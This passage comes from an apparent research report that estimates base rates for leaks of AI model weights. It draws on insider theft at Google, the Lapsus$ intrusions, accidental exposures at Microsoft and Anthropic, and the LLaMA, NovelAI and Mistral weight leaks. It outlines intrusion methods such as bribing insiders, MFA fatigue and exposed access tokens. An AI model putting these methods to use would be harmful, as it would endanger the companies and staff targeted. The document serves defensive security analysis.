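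The theft counts as one leak, although prosecutors' estimates of its size grew as they investigated. The first indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, put the number of files at more than 500, and the second doubled that. By the trial, according to The Wire China, prosecutors alleged that he had taken more than 1,200 documents with over 14,000 pages, containing 105 trade secrets.

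A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* records. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

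On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, though Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

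The partial acquittal shows how a count can depend on the legal category used. Someone counting AI-related espionage convictions would have added Ding's case in January and removed it in August. A leak rate should still include the case, because Ding put copies of the files beyond Google's control.

The Justice Department says that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, but according to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone. A count of thefts should still include the case, because Google could no longer control who saw the files, though a strict count of secrets that reached a competitor might leave it out.

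### The allegations at xAI

xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, made similar accusations in a civil suit in August 2025. It alleges that a former engineer copied confidential files about its AI technology to a personal system in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. It also alleges that the engineer admitted in a meeting to taking files and covering the traces.

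These are one party's allegations, and they concern trade secrets in general, so the suit does not confirm that any weights leaked. If they are true, the case resembles the CERT thefts more closely than Ding's does, because the copying, the new job and the resignation came close together.

Civil suits like this one could add cases to the record that CERT's selection rules would exclude because they never led to a prosecution. But a company may sue partly to discourage rivals from hiring its staff, so a count of lawsuits would include some accusations that are exaggerated or wrong.

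### A rate per person

A base rate requires knowing how many other Google employees could have taken the same files as Ding, and that number is missing. With that number for many companies, an estimator could calculate a yearly theft rate per person with access and apply it to a developer's access list.

Let q be the chance that one person with access takes the file in a given year, and n the number of people with access. Each person refrains with probability 1 − q. If they act independently, all n refrain with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one takes the file is:

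P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Nevo's example of a lab head with 50 trusted employees has the same structure, but here q refers to a definite period. The table shows the result for three values of q.

| People with access | q = 1 in 100,000 | q = 1 in 10,000 | q = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

The middle column is an illustration that assumes a q of 1 in 10,000, since no study has measured q for model weights. When the result is small, it is approximately n × q, so a tenfold error in q changes it as much as a tenfold change in the number of people with access. For 500 people and a q of 1 in 10,000, the equivalent rate is about 0.05 per firm-year.

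Choosing n is harder than counting the people on an access list, because some insiders steal material they don't have permission to see. In the 21 foreign-beneficiary cases where Collins and colleagues knew what access the insider had, only 11 insiders had permission to see the stolen material. If thefts of weights followed that pattern, the total rate would be nearly twice the rate for people on the list alone. The broader set of 48 cases, in which almost three-quarters of the thieves had permission, suggests an increase of about a third.

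People also differ in how likely they are to steal, and the same person's risk changes over time. Suppose 15% of staff leave each year. Their final months then make up 0.15/12, or 1.25%, of all the months staff work. If 56% of thefts fall in those months, as in the CERT cases, the risk in a final month is about 100 times the risk in any other month. The multiple depends on the assumed turnover and on prosecuted cases, but q should probably be higher for a developer that is losing staff quickly to competitors.

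People also don't always act independently. About 19% of the insiders in the CERT study worked with at least one other insider, and an outside group may try to recruit several employees at once, as the extortion gang Lapsus$ did at companies it targeted. For a given q, if thefts tend to happen together, a developer is less likely to have any theft in a year but more likely to have several.

To estimate q, researchers would need three figures from developers: the number of people who could copy the weights each year, including by borrowing a colleague's access; the number of confirmed thefts, including those handled privately; and the share of thefts that the company's monitoring would miss. The company could estimate that share by having testers try to copy a dummy file out of the network. Governments hold comparable figures on espionage by people with security clearances, but those people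 have passed background checks and face much heavier penalties, so their rate may underestimate the rate at a technology company.

Even if no thefts occurred, it would take years to show that q is low. If N person-years are observed without a theft, values of q above about 3/N become implausible, because each would have produced at least one theft with more than 95% probability. Ruling out a q of 1 in 10,000 or more would therefore take about 30,000 person-years. Twelve developers with 500 such people each would need five years to accumulate that many, and the result would hold only if their monitoring could have detected a theft.

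## The Lapsus$ thefts of source code, 2021 to 2022

Outsiders also steal guarded files, sometimes by paying insiders to help. From late 2021 to September 2022, a group called Lapsus$ stole source code from some of the largest technology companies and put much of it online. These thefts are closer to a checkpoint leak than most breaches are, because the thieves went after private files and strangers ended up with copies.

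### Who the thieves were and how they got in

The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (August 2023). The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. Its channel on Telegram, a messaging app, had tens of thousands of followers, and the group used it to announce attacks, advertise for insiders and run polls on whom to attack next. The Board received no evidence linking the group to any government.

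Lapsus$ said it wanted only money, but the Board also thought fame, amusement and politics were plausible motives. The FBI told the Board that it knew of no sales of the stolen data and had found no evidence that anyone paid a ransom. Other experts said some victims had paid.

The group mostly got in by logging in to other people's accounts. The Board and Microsoft, which investigated the group both as a security company and as a victim, describe much the same methods. Members gained access by buying stolen passwords, tricking employees and help desks, and paying staff at target companies or their suppliers. They offered some telephone company workers as much as $20,000 a week. The researchers who briefed the Board did not see the group exploit any previously unknown software flaws.

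A theft that starts with a bribed employee is both an insider theft and an outside attack, so adding an insider rate to an outsider rate will count it twice if both rates include it.

### Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft

On 23 February 2022, Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, learned of an intrusion. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* (2022), it confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and "some Nvidia proprietary information" and had begun leaking them. Nvidia did not say how much information was taken or whether it included source code.

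Lapsus$ claimed much more. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*, the group said it had been inside Nvidia's servers for over a week and had taken at least 1 terabyte (1,000 GB) of data. It also took credit for leaking the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving game graphics with AI. The Cyber Safety Review Board puts the amount released at about 150 GB.

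Some of the leaked material was useful to other criminals. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* lists more than 70,000 employee email addresses and hashed passwords, many of which hackers later cracked. The files also contained two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to prove its software was genuine. Windows still accepted them for some purposes, and HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that attackers soon used one to disguise malicious programs.

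Lapsus$ first asked Nvidia for a payment, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, and then told the company to remove a feature that limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards and to make its driver software open source. When the extortion failed, the group offered to sell a way around the mining limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Board could not establish whether anyone bought it.

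Lapsus$ leaked Samsung's data next, posting a 190 GB torrent, a download that users share among themselves, on 4 March, according to Notebookcheck. SiliconANGLE's *Source code stolen in Samsung data breach* (2022) reports the group's claim that the files included the code that starts up Samsung devices, algorithms for unlocking them with biometrics, and confidential code from the chip designer Qualcomm. On 7 March Samsung confirmed the theft of "some source code" for its Galaxy devices, but did not say how much was taken or name the thieves. It is not publicly known whether Lapsus$ had asked Samsung for anything.

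On Sunday 20 March the group claimed to have broken into Microsoft. As proof, it posted a screenshot of internal code repositories (Paganini, 2022, *Lapsus$ extortion gang leaked the source code for some Microsoft projects*). It then released code from more than 250 projects, which it said included 90% of the code for the Bing search engine and 45% of the code for Bing Maps and the Cortana assistant. TechRadar's *The Microsoft source code breach may be much bigger than we thought* gives the compressed size of the download, 9 GB, while the Board's figure is about 37 GB.

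Microsoft confirmed that Lapsus$ had compromised one account with limited access, and said that no customer code or data was involved. Its security team was already investigating the account when the group boasted about the break-in. The boast led the team to act faster, and the team cut the intruders off mid-operation. Microsoft reported no ransom demand. It noted that the group sometimes tried to extort its victims and sometimes just published what it had stolen.

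| Victim | What the company confirmed | What the group claimed to have | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, February 2022 | Credentials and "proprietary information", no volume | At least 1 TB | About 150 GB |
| Samsung, March 2022 | Some Galaxy source code, no volume | 190 GB | 190 GB |
| Microsoft, March 2022 | Access through one account, no volume | Code from over 250 projects | About 37 GB |

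The published volumes are the most reliable figures, since anyone could download the files and check their size. Only the group's own claim supports the rest of the terabyte it said it took from Nvidia. The Board's list of stolen data combines victims' disclosures with press reports and attackers' claims. One entry lists more than 10 petabytes (10 million GB) stolen from a telecommunications company, which would take about three months to copy at 10 gigabits per second. Even the published volumes are large enough to be relevant to checkpoints, since the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

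### Arrests, and why large companies fell

Police in London announced seven arrests on 24 March 2022, two days after the Microsoft code appeared. On 29 March the group said it was "back from vacation", and it then published 70 GB from another technology company. British prosecutors charged two teenagers on 1 April, and Brazilian police arrested a suspected member in October. The FBI last saw the group active in September 2022 and thought the arrests were probably why it stopped.

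That month, a Lapsus$ member stole material from the video game company Rockstar Games. Lanterman (2023) reports that a court found that an 18-year-old from Oxford belonged to the group and had leaked clips of an unreleased game while breaking his bail conditions. Doctors had judged him unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts. In December 2023 a judge ordered him held indefinitely in a secure hospital. A 17-year-old member received a youth rehabilitation order, a community sentence with supervision.

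The Board attributed the group's success mainly to companies' weak control over who could log in. Many checked logins with codes sent by text message, which a thief could receive by taking over the employee's phone number. Others let employees approve a login with one tap, and some employees approved a thief's login after repeated requests. Companies had also given outside support firms access to sensitive systems without defending those firms as carefully as they defended themselves.

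Expensive security products did little against these methods. The companies that coped best had several layers of defence, login checks that are hard to bypass by tricking people, and a response plan they had practised. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence that a company belongs in a safer reference class.

The Board's review can't be used to calculate a rate of successful attacks, because the Board approached victims that had already disclosed an attack, and some of them declined to take part. Lapsus$ also failed against some targets, but nobody has published a count of its attempts.

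### A count over 100 firm-years

One way to estimate a rate is to fix a list of companies and count every theft from them, whoever was responsible. For example, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Cisco and Adobe from 2016 to 2025 give 100 firm-years.

A case counts if the company confirmed that an outsider had got in, and if either the company's own statement or the published files show that the outsider copied source code. Subsidiaries count as part of their owners. Four cases qualify:

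- Microsoft, 2020. The attackers behind the SolarWinds operation got into Microsoft's code repositories. In the final update on its investigation, in February 2021, Microsoft said they had downloaded some code for its Azure, Intune and Exchange products.
- Amazon, 2021. An intruder copied code from Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming service, and someone posted it online. Twitch confirmed that October that the exposed data consisted mainly of documents from its source-code repository.
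- Nvidia, 2022. Nvidia confirmed the theft of proprietary information, and Lapsus$ published code.
- Microsoft, 2022. Microsoft confirmed the compromised account, and Lapsus$ published code.

The other seven companies have no publicly known case that clearly qualifies. The rate is 4/100, or 0.04 per firm-year. At that rate, a company has about a 4% chance of at least one such theft in a year and an 18% chance over five years.

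This is about ten times the 0.4% a year that came from combining the British survey of large businesses with Verizon's figure for trade secrets. A higher rate makes sense because every company on this list has code that outsiders would go out of their way to steal, which most large British businesses do not. Thefts from these ten also make the news, so fewer of them go unrecorded.

### How far the rate moves

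The rate depends heavily on what counts as a confirmed theft. Under the strictest test, the company itself must say that outsiders took source code, and only Microsoft in 2020 and Twitch did. In 2022, Nvidia did not mention code, and Microsoft acknowledged the access without confirming what the thieves had copied.

A looser test would include three disputed cases. AMD said in March 2020 that someone had stolen files about its graphics products, but it described them as test files. In October 2024 a hacker claimed to have Cisco's source code, but Cisco said the files came from a public site for customers, where a few had been available by mistake. Microsoft reported in March 2024 that Russian state hackers had got into some of its code repositories, but didn't say whether they had copied anything.

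Insiders and business partners account for at least five more leaks. Part of the Windows 10 code that Microsoft shares with partners appeared online in 2017. In 2018 someone posted code that starts up iPhones, which an Apple employee had reportedly taken. Intel blamed a leak in 2020 on a person with authorised access, and another in 2022 on a third party. The fifth is Linwei Ding's theft from Google, although much of what he took was design documents rather than code.

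| What is counted | Cases | Rate per firm-year |
|---|---|---|
| The company said that outsiders took source code | 2 | 0.02 |
| Main count | 4 | 0.04 |
| Main count plus disputed cases | 7 | 0.07 |
| All of these plus leaks by insiders and partners | 12 | 0.12 |

The last figure is a minimum, because companies often deal with insider thefts privately. Prosecutors have also charged three former Apple engineers with taking files from the company's car project, and anyone making a fuller count would have to decide which of those files were code. Including code that companies publish by mistake would also raise the figure.

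With so few cases, chance affects the estimated rate as much as definitions do. If thefts were independent, four in 100 firm-years would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.10 thefts per firm-year.

The four thefts were not independent, because Lapsus$ committed two of them within a month. Counting campaigns instead of thefts reduces the sample from four to three, which widens the 95% range to roughly 0.008 to 0.12 if each campaign hits an average of 4/3 panel companies. Had police caught the group's members in January 2022, the main count would be two. Clustering also makes 0.04 a poor forecast for any single year.

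Microsoft accounts for half of the main count, but that alone is not a good reason to assign it a higher rate than the other companies. If four thefts fell at random on ten equally exposed companies, the chance that at least one company would be hit more than once is 1 − (10 × 9 × 8 × 7)/10^4, or about 50%.

The panel is only illustrative. Its companies were famous by 2025, and anyone choosing them now already knows about the thefts from Microsoft and Nvidia. Including Samsung would add one theft and ten firm-years, raising the rate to 5/110, or about 0.045. That is a small change, but adding more companies because they had suffered thefts would keep raising the rate. A fairer test would choose companies without regard to their security history, such as the 50 largest software firms by revenue in 2015.

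### Thieves who keep quiet

Lapsus$ was very easy to detect. Three of the four thefts in the main count became known because someone published the files or boasted about having them.

A quieter intruder can stay for a long time, as happened at F5, a case outside the panel. F5 is an American company whose equipment manages and protects traffic to large websites and corporate networks. In October 2025 it disclosed that a state-backed attacker had kept long-term access to its systems and downloaded files, including some of the source code for BIG-IP, its main product line, and information about security flaws that F5 was still working on. F5 had discovered the intrusion in August, and Bloomberg reported that the attacker had been inside for at least a year. The US Justice Department had allowed F5 to delay disclosure, so the theft stayed out of the public record for two months after F5 discovered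 it.

The panel's one comparable case is Microsoft in 2020, which became known after the security company FireEye found the same attackers in its own network. If companies detect and disclose only a quarter of quiet thefts, that case would represent four actual thefts, raising the main count from four to seven and the rate to 0.07 per firm-year. Nobody knows the true fraction, but officials from the FBI and America's civilian cybersecurity agency told the Cyber Safety Review Board that victims sometimes hire private investigators and never report the attack to the government.

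### Source code and checkpoints in daily use

Source code is a good stand-in for a model checkpoint in some ways. Both cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. Companies tend to store both centrally, so one intrusion can expose a lot. Lapsus$ needed only one compromised account to publish code from more than 250 Microsoft projects.

Source code differs most from model checkpoints in who needs a copy. Programmers can't fix code without reading it, and the usual tools put a full copy of a project on each programmer's computer. So in a large company, thousands of ordinary accounts can download valuable code. This suited Lapsus$, whose main skill was taking over such accounts.

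People can use a model without having its weights. A chatbot user receives only answers, and most of the developer's staff can work the same way. The 2024 report for RAND argues that this makes weights easier to protect. People use the weights constantly, but few uses require read access to the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that answers requests without releasing the file. A thief who took over a typical employee's account could then question the model but not copy it.

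RAND contrasts weights with a model's architecture, the design that specifies how its parts fit together. The architecture contains little information, many researchers and engineers need to know it, and someone could leave with it memorized. In this respect, the architecture resembles source code much more than a checkpoint does.

The advantage exists only if the developer restricts access. Researchers who train a model further or study its internals often need the weights themselves, and a team in a hurry may let everyone download them. A misaligned research model on a university's shared storage could be as widely available to colleagues as any code project. Based on access alone, the leak rate for source code may be about right for such a model, though thieves would probably be less interested in it than in Nvidia's code.

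The panel also counts the theft of any code, so losing a few of its thousands of projects would be enough to include Microsoft. Bleeping Computer reported in 2022 that the files Lapsus$ released did not appear to include Microsoft's desktop software, such as Windows or Office. The chance of losing one particular project must be lower than the chance of losing at least one of thousands, so 0.04 is probably too high for a developer worried about a single, closely guarded checkpoint.

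Companies may also guard code less closely because they don't expect its loss to harm them severely. Microsoft said after the theft that it does not rely on the secrecy of its code for security. Stolen code also goes out of date as the owner changes it, and running it may require the company's other systems. But a finished checkpoint keeps working with widely available software even after its developer releases newer models, so the developer has more reason to restrict access to it than to most code.

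Interrupting a theft may also protect a checkpoint better than it protects source code. Lapsus$ still had 37 GB of usable source code to publish after Microsoft cut it off, because each project is useful without the others. A large checkpoint with half its layers missing will not run as the original model, so stopping the theft midway could prevent a useful leak. The panel count treats partial thefts of code as full events, which is another reason to expect a lower rate for complete checkpoints.

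## Accidental publication at Microsoft in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026

Private files also leak when an employee publishes more than they meant to. The count of source-code thefts at ten large companies left out such cases. Three well-documented ones happened at companies that build AI, one at Microsoft and two at Anthropic. The Microsoft employee was trying to share AI models.

### Microsoft's link to 38 terabytes

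In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft posted a link on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Readers could use it to download the project's image-recognition models from Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a SAS token, a signature that gives anyone with the link access to files. Whoever creates such a link chooses whether it covers one file, one folder or a whole storage account, what visitors may do there, and when it expires.

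This link gave access to the whole account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held 38 terabytes of private files besides the models. They included backups of two employees' work computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Visitors could also change files, so an attacker could have replaced the public models with versions that ran malicious code on users' computers.

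The link was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone at Microsoft extended it to 2051. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link on 22 June 2023 while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Microsoft disabled it two days later, when it was almost three years old.

Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the account held the backups and messages, and said that they included no customer data. It did not give their total volume. Neither company reports that anyone else copied the files, but Azure logs the use of such links only if the account's owner turns logging on, so earlier visitors may have gone unnoticed. TechTarget quotes Wiz researcher Shir Tamari as saying that practically anyone could have found the link.

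### Two exposures in a week at Anthropic

On 26 March 2026, Fortune magazine told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the system storing material for the company's website made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Many of the files were unused images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. Fortune (2026) reports that two security researchers had separately found the draft. Anthropic blamed human error and said that the files did not involve its core infrastructure or AI systems.

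Five days later, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with Claude. Programmers can install the tool from npm, a public registry of software packages. The packaged code is normally compressed into a form that is hard to read, but this version also contained a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code back to the original. According to InfoQ (2026), the map pointed to a publicly downloadable archive of the original code in Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files.

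Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, more specifically blamed a step that an employee had to do by hand and that software should have done, in a post quoted in ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. One outside researcher suspected that someone had bypassed the usual release safeguards, but *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied this. If the denial is right, the usual safeguards failed to stop the file, and any earlier release could have leaked in the same way. The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model.

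Copies spread within hours. VentureBeat (2026) reports that by 4:23 a.m. New York time an intern at another company had posted a download link on X, and that programmers soon put copies on GitHub. Anthropic quickly replaced the package with a clean version, according to heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026), but other people already had the code.

Anthropic then sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice. Because the company claimed that most forks (linked copies of a repository) infringed as much as the original, GitHub disabled the whole network of more than 8,100 repositories (PiunikaWeb, 2026). GitHub also disabled legitimate forks of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos trying to yank its leaked source code* (2026) reports that the company called this an accident.

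The takedowns made copies harder to find on one website but did not contain the leak. A programmer used AI tools to rewrite the program in other languages, hoping to keep it available without risking a takedown, and Slashdot reports that the new version became popular too. Nobody can rewrite a checkpoint this way, but a person who has downloaded one doesn't need to, because they can run it privately.

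Anthropic had apparently made a similar mistake before. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, and InfoQ mentions reports of source maps in several versions that year. A takedown notice from March 2025 supports these reports. In it, Anthropic (2025) asked GitHub to remove a coding assistant whose makers said they had built it from code extracted from the Claude Code package. GitHub removed 15 repositories in response.

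### One wrong setting and no working check

All three exposures began with routine work: sharing models with other researchers, uploading a picture for a website, and releasing a software update. In each case one setting was wrong, and nothing stopped the files from becoming public.

Defaults explain much of what happened at Anthropic. The website system made files public unless someone chose otherwise, and Bun, which Anthropic used to build Claude Code, produces source maps unless someone turns them off. An employee who forgot to change either default even once could therefore cause a leak. InfoQ lists simple precautions, such as keeping a list of the files that may go into a package or printing a package's contents before publishing it.

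Microsoft's scanner for public code had detected the link, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. The storage account also looked private to anyone inspecting its settings, because Azure does not record the creation of such links. A developer that audits only the permissions on its checkpoint storage could miss the same problem.

Companies outside the AI industry make these mistakes too. Nolan reports that in late 2025 Apple shipped a redesigned App Store website with debugging files left active, which made the site's code readable in any browser. Apple had no confirmed theft by outsiders in the ten-company count, but a count of accidental publications would include at least this case.

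### How often public code contains secrets

The largest regular count of publishing errors covers secrets, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 28.65 million new secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing exposed secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

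GitGuardian's report also gives a denominator, which most breach statistics lack. People made 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes to code) in 2025, so there were about 15 secrets per 1,000 commits. The report describes this as 1.5% of commits containing a secret, but the true share may be lower because one commit can contain several.

Many of these secrets are harmless because they have expired or give access to nothing important. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in one type of configuration file for AI tools, but could confirm only 2,117 (8.8%) as still working. Those that work can stay dangerous for years, though. More than 64% of the secrets that worked in 2022 still worked when GitGuardian retested them in January 2026.

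A leaked secret matters for checkpoints if it gives access to where they are stored. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a search for secrets connected with the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz, which sells security products, found working secrets from 65% of the companies it examined. One company had exposed a token for Hugging Face, a site for storing and sharing AI models, that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else used it.

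Wiz searched old and deleted code as well as recent work, so the 65% is not a yearly rate. It is also much higher than the share of companies whose checkpoints were exposed, since most of the secrets gave access to other things. But the Hugging Face token shows that a mistake in a line of code can expose a thousand private checkpoints.

### Releases as the unit of exposure

The firm-year is a reasonable unit of exposure for theft, because attackers can try at any time. An accidental publication can happen only when someone publishes, shares or changes the permissions on something. The natural denominator is therefore the number of such releases, including shared links and uploaded files, since a company that makes 500 a year has far more chances to make a mistake than one that makes two.

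The trend in GitGuardian's figures depends on whether exposed secrets are counted per year or per commit. The yearly number rose by 34% in 2025, but the number of public commits rose by about 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. AI coding tools could similarly increase the yearly number of leaks of other files by making releases more frequent, even if each release became slightly less likely to cause a leak.

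Let p be the chance that a release exposes a private file, c the chance that an outsider copies the file before the company notices, and n the number of releases in a year. If releases are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

P = 1 − (1 − p × c)^n

The Microsoft link and the Claude Code leak suggest very different values of c. Thousands of programmers use Claude Code, and one of them noticed the source map within hours. Microsoft's link was in an old image-recognition project that few people were examining, and it apparently went unreported for almost three years. Automated scanning is narrowing this difference, and Nolan notes that AI coding tools make such searches easier.

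An estimate of p from Claude Code alone is probably too high for software in general, since this section discusses the tool only because it leaked. Its two reported leaks were about 13 months apart. If Anthropic published 250 versions in that time (an invented figure), the rate would be 2/250, or 0.8% per release. Releases also aren't independent. A wrong setting can carry over from one version to the next until someone corrects it, so ten faulty releases may reflect a single mistake.

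### Which checkpoints people share

Developers have few chances to publish a frontier checkpoint by accident, because updating an online service does not involve putting the weights on a public site. A company that hosts fine-tuning has to set permissions for every new model, but a mistake there may expose the model only to other customers.

Misaligned research models are much more exposed, because researchers often share models so that others can check or extend their work. The risk is greatest for a group that publishes some models and withholds others, especially if it keeps both in the same place. *DACE*, for instance, was released without the attacking model's weights. Anyone preparing a release like that has to exclude the right folder, both the first time and whenever they update the files.

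Suppose, for illustration, that p × c is 1 in 1,000 for a withheld checkpoint. A research group that shares files 200 times a year would have an 18% chance of at least one leak that year, while a developer that publishes model files twice a year would have a 0.2% chance. The group's risk would be about 90 times the developer's, even if both were equally careful each time.

### Do closed developers ever package weights?

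A frontier developer might reply that Claude Code is a poor comparison for model weights. Client software has to be shipped to customers, so a packaging error can expose its source code, whereas a closed developer never packages its weights for release.

Developers that keep their best models closed sometimes publish others. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights, described in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), while keeping its most advanced models private (Fortune, 2025). Shortly before the launch, people noticed public pages bearing the models' names on a model-sharing site, under accounts that included OpenAI staff. The evidence in TaoDaily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* is mostly screenshots of pages since deleted, and OpenAI was about to publish those models anyway. But an employee preparing such a release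 could upload the wrong checkpoint, such as one without the final safety training.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then withdrew them within hours because they had skipped a required safety test. People had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, 404 Media reports. Microsoft requires a safety board to approve each model before publication, according to Slashdot. A strict count of leaks would exclude this case because the researchers meant to publish the weights, but it shows that a missed step in a release can put a checkpoint permanently beyond its developer's control.

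A packaging error is unlikely to release a closed flagship model, because the model's weights are far larger than a software package and don't need to be on the machine that builds one. But files can be exposed without being packaged for release. Microsoft's 38 terabytes became public because they shared a storage account with files that Microsoft meant to publish, and the 1,000 private models were at risk because of a token in a deleted copy of some code.

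An estimate for a closed developer should therefore count only releases that could expose the weights through shared storage or a leaked secret, whatever the employee intends to publish. Wiz recommends using a separate storage account for anything shared with outsiders. If a developer does this and keeps the keys to its checkpoint storage out of its code, even hundreds of software releases a year should add little to the chance of leaking a frontier checkpoint.

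## Model weights that did leak: NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral, 2022 to 2024

Outsiders obtained withheld models from NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. An intruder stole NovelAI's weights. Meta and Mistral had given theirs to selected people outside the company, and in each case someone with a copy posted it online. The accidents at Microsoft and Anthropic exposed private files to the public, but nobody is known to have obtained a withheld model through them.

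### The intrusion at NovelAI

The American company Anlatan runs NovelAI, a paid website for writing stories and making pictures with AI. The site launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. Subscribers typed a description and received a picture, so nobody outside the company needed the weights. Anlatan said at the time that an intruder had got into its code repositories on 6 October. The image model and the service's code were soon available as a torrent.

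Anlatan was still trying to get copies removed eight weeks later. In a takedown notice of 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository and 23 forks of it. The repository linked to the leaked files and contained some of the company's server code. The company said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code". Judging by its name, the repository offered a version for computers with little graphics memory. If so, people were already adapting the model to run on cheaper hardware.

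Thieves can steal source code from a large company without gaining access to its model checkpoints. NovelAI lost both in one intrusion, perhaps because a small company is more likely to store them where the same accounts can access both.

### LLaMA and the link inside the torrent

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It shared the weights free of charge, only with people it had approved and only for non-commercial research. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta decided case by case, and academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society could apply.

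On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a torrent of the models on the anonymous forum 4chan. The Verge article *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the files with Meta's official release and found that they matched.

The most detailed account of the route comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped to spread the model. In an interview transcript he published as shawwn (2023), he said the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download. He found a working download link among the first files to arrive, evidently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. Like Microsoft's link to its storage account, it worked for anyone who had it. It delivered the models from Meta's own servers at 220 MB per second, so all four could be downloaded in about 18 minutes.

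Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that didn't charge for downloads, and changed his download script to use the new copy.

He doubted that a Meta employee was responsible. He assumed that Meta had generated a separate link for each approved person, which would let it identify the leaker from its records. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left a personal identifier in the files. Meta did not publicly name anyone. It told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", so the leaker may have lied to get approved. The case would still count as a leak by a recipient, because Meta itself sent out the weights.

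On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository, and GitHub disabled a network of 403 repositories. The takedown removed a convenient script, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub. CyberScoop reported that someone had even proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own research pages on GitHub. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reports that Meta would continue its open research practices.

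In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and called the leak predictable (Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023). They asked him to explain by 15 June how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop the model from spreading. Meta does not appear to have published a reply. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. In July Meta released its next model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

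The number of people who had LLaMA lawfully is still unknown. Meta said in its *Llama 2* announcement that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, but that total includes four months of requests made after the leak, and Meta did not say how many it had granted.

### A Mistral customer's copy

Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The user did not say who had made it. People noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, usually with a small loss of quality. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose.

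Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended the speculation within days. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for the leak. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, and Mistral had put an identifying watermark in it.

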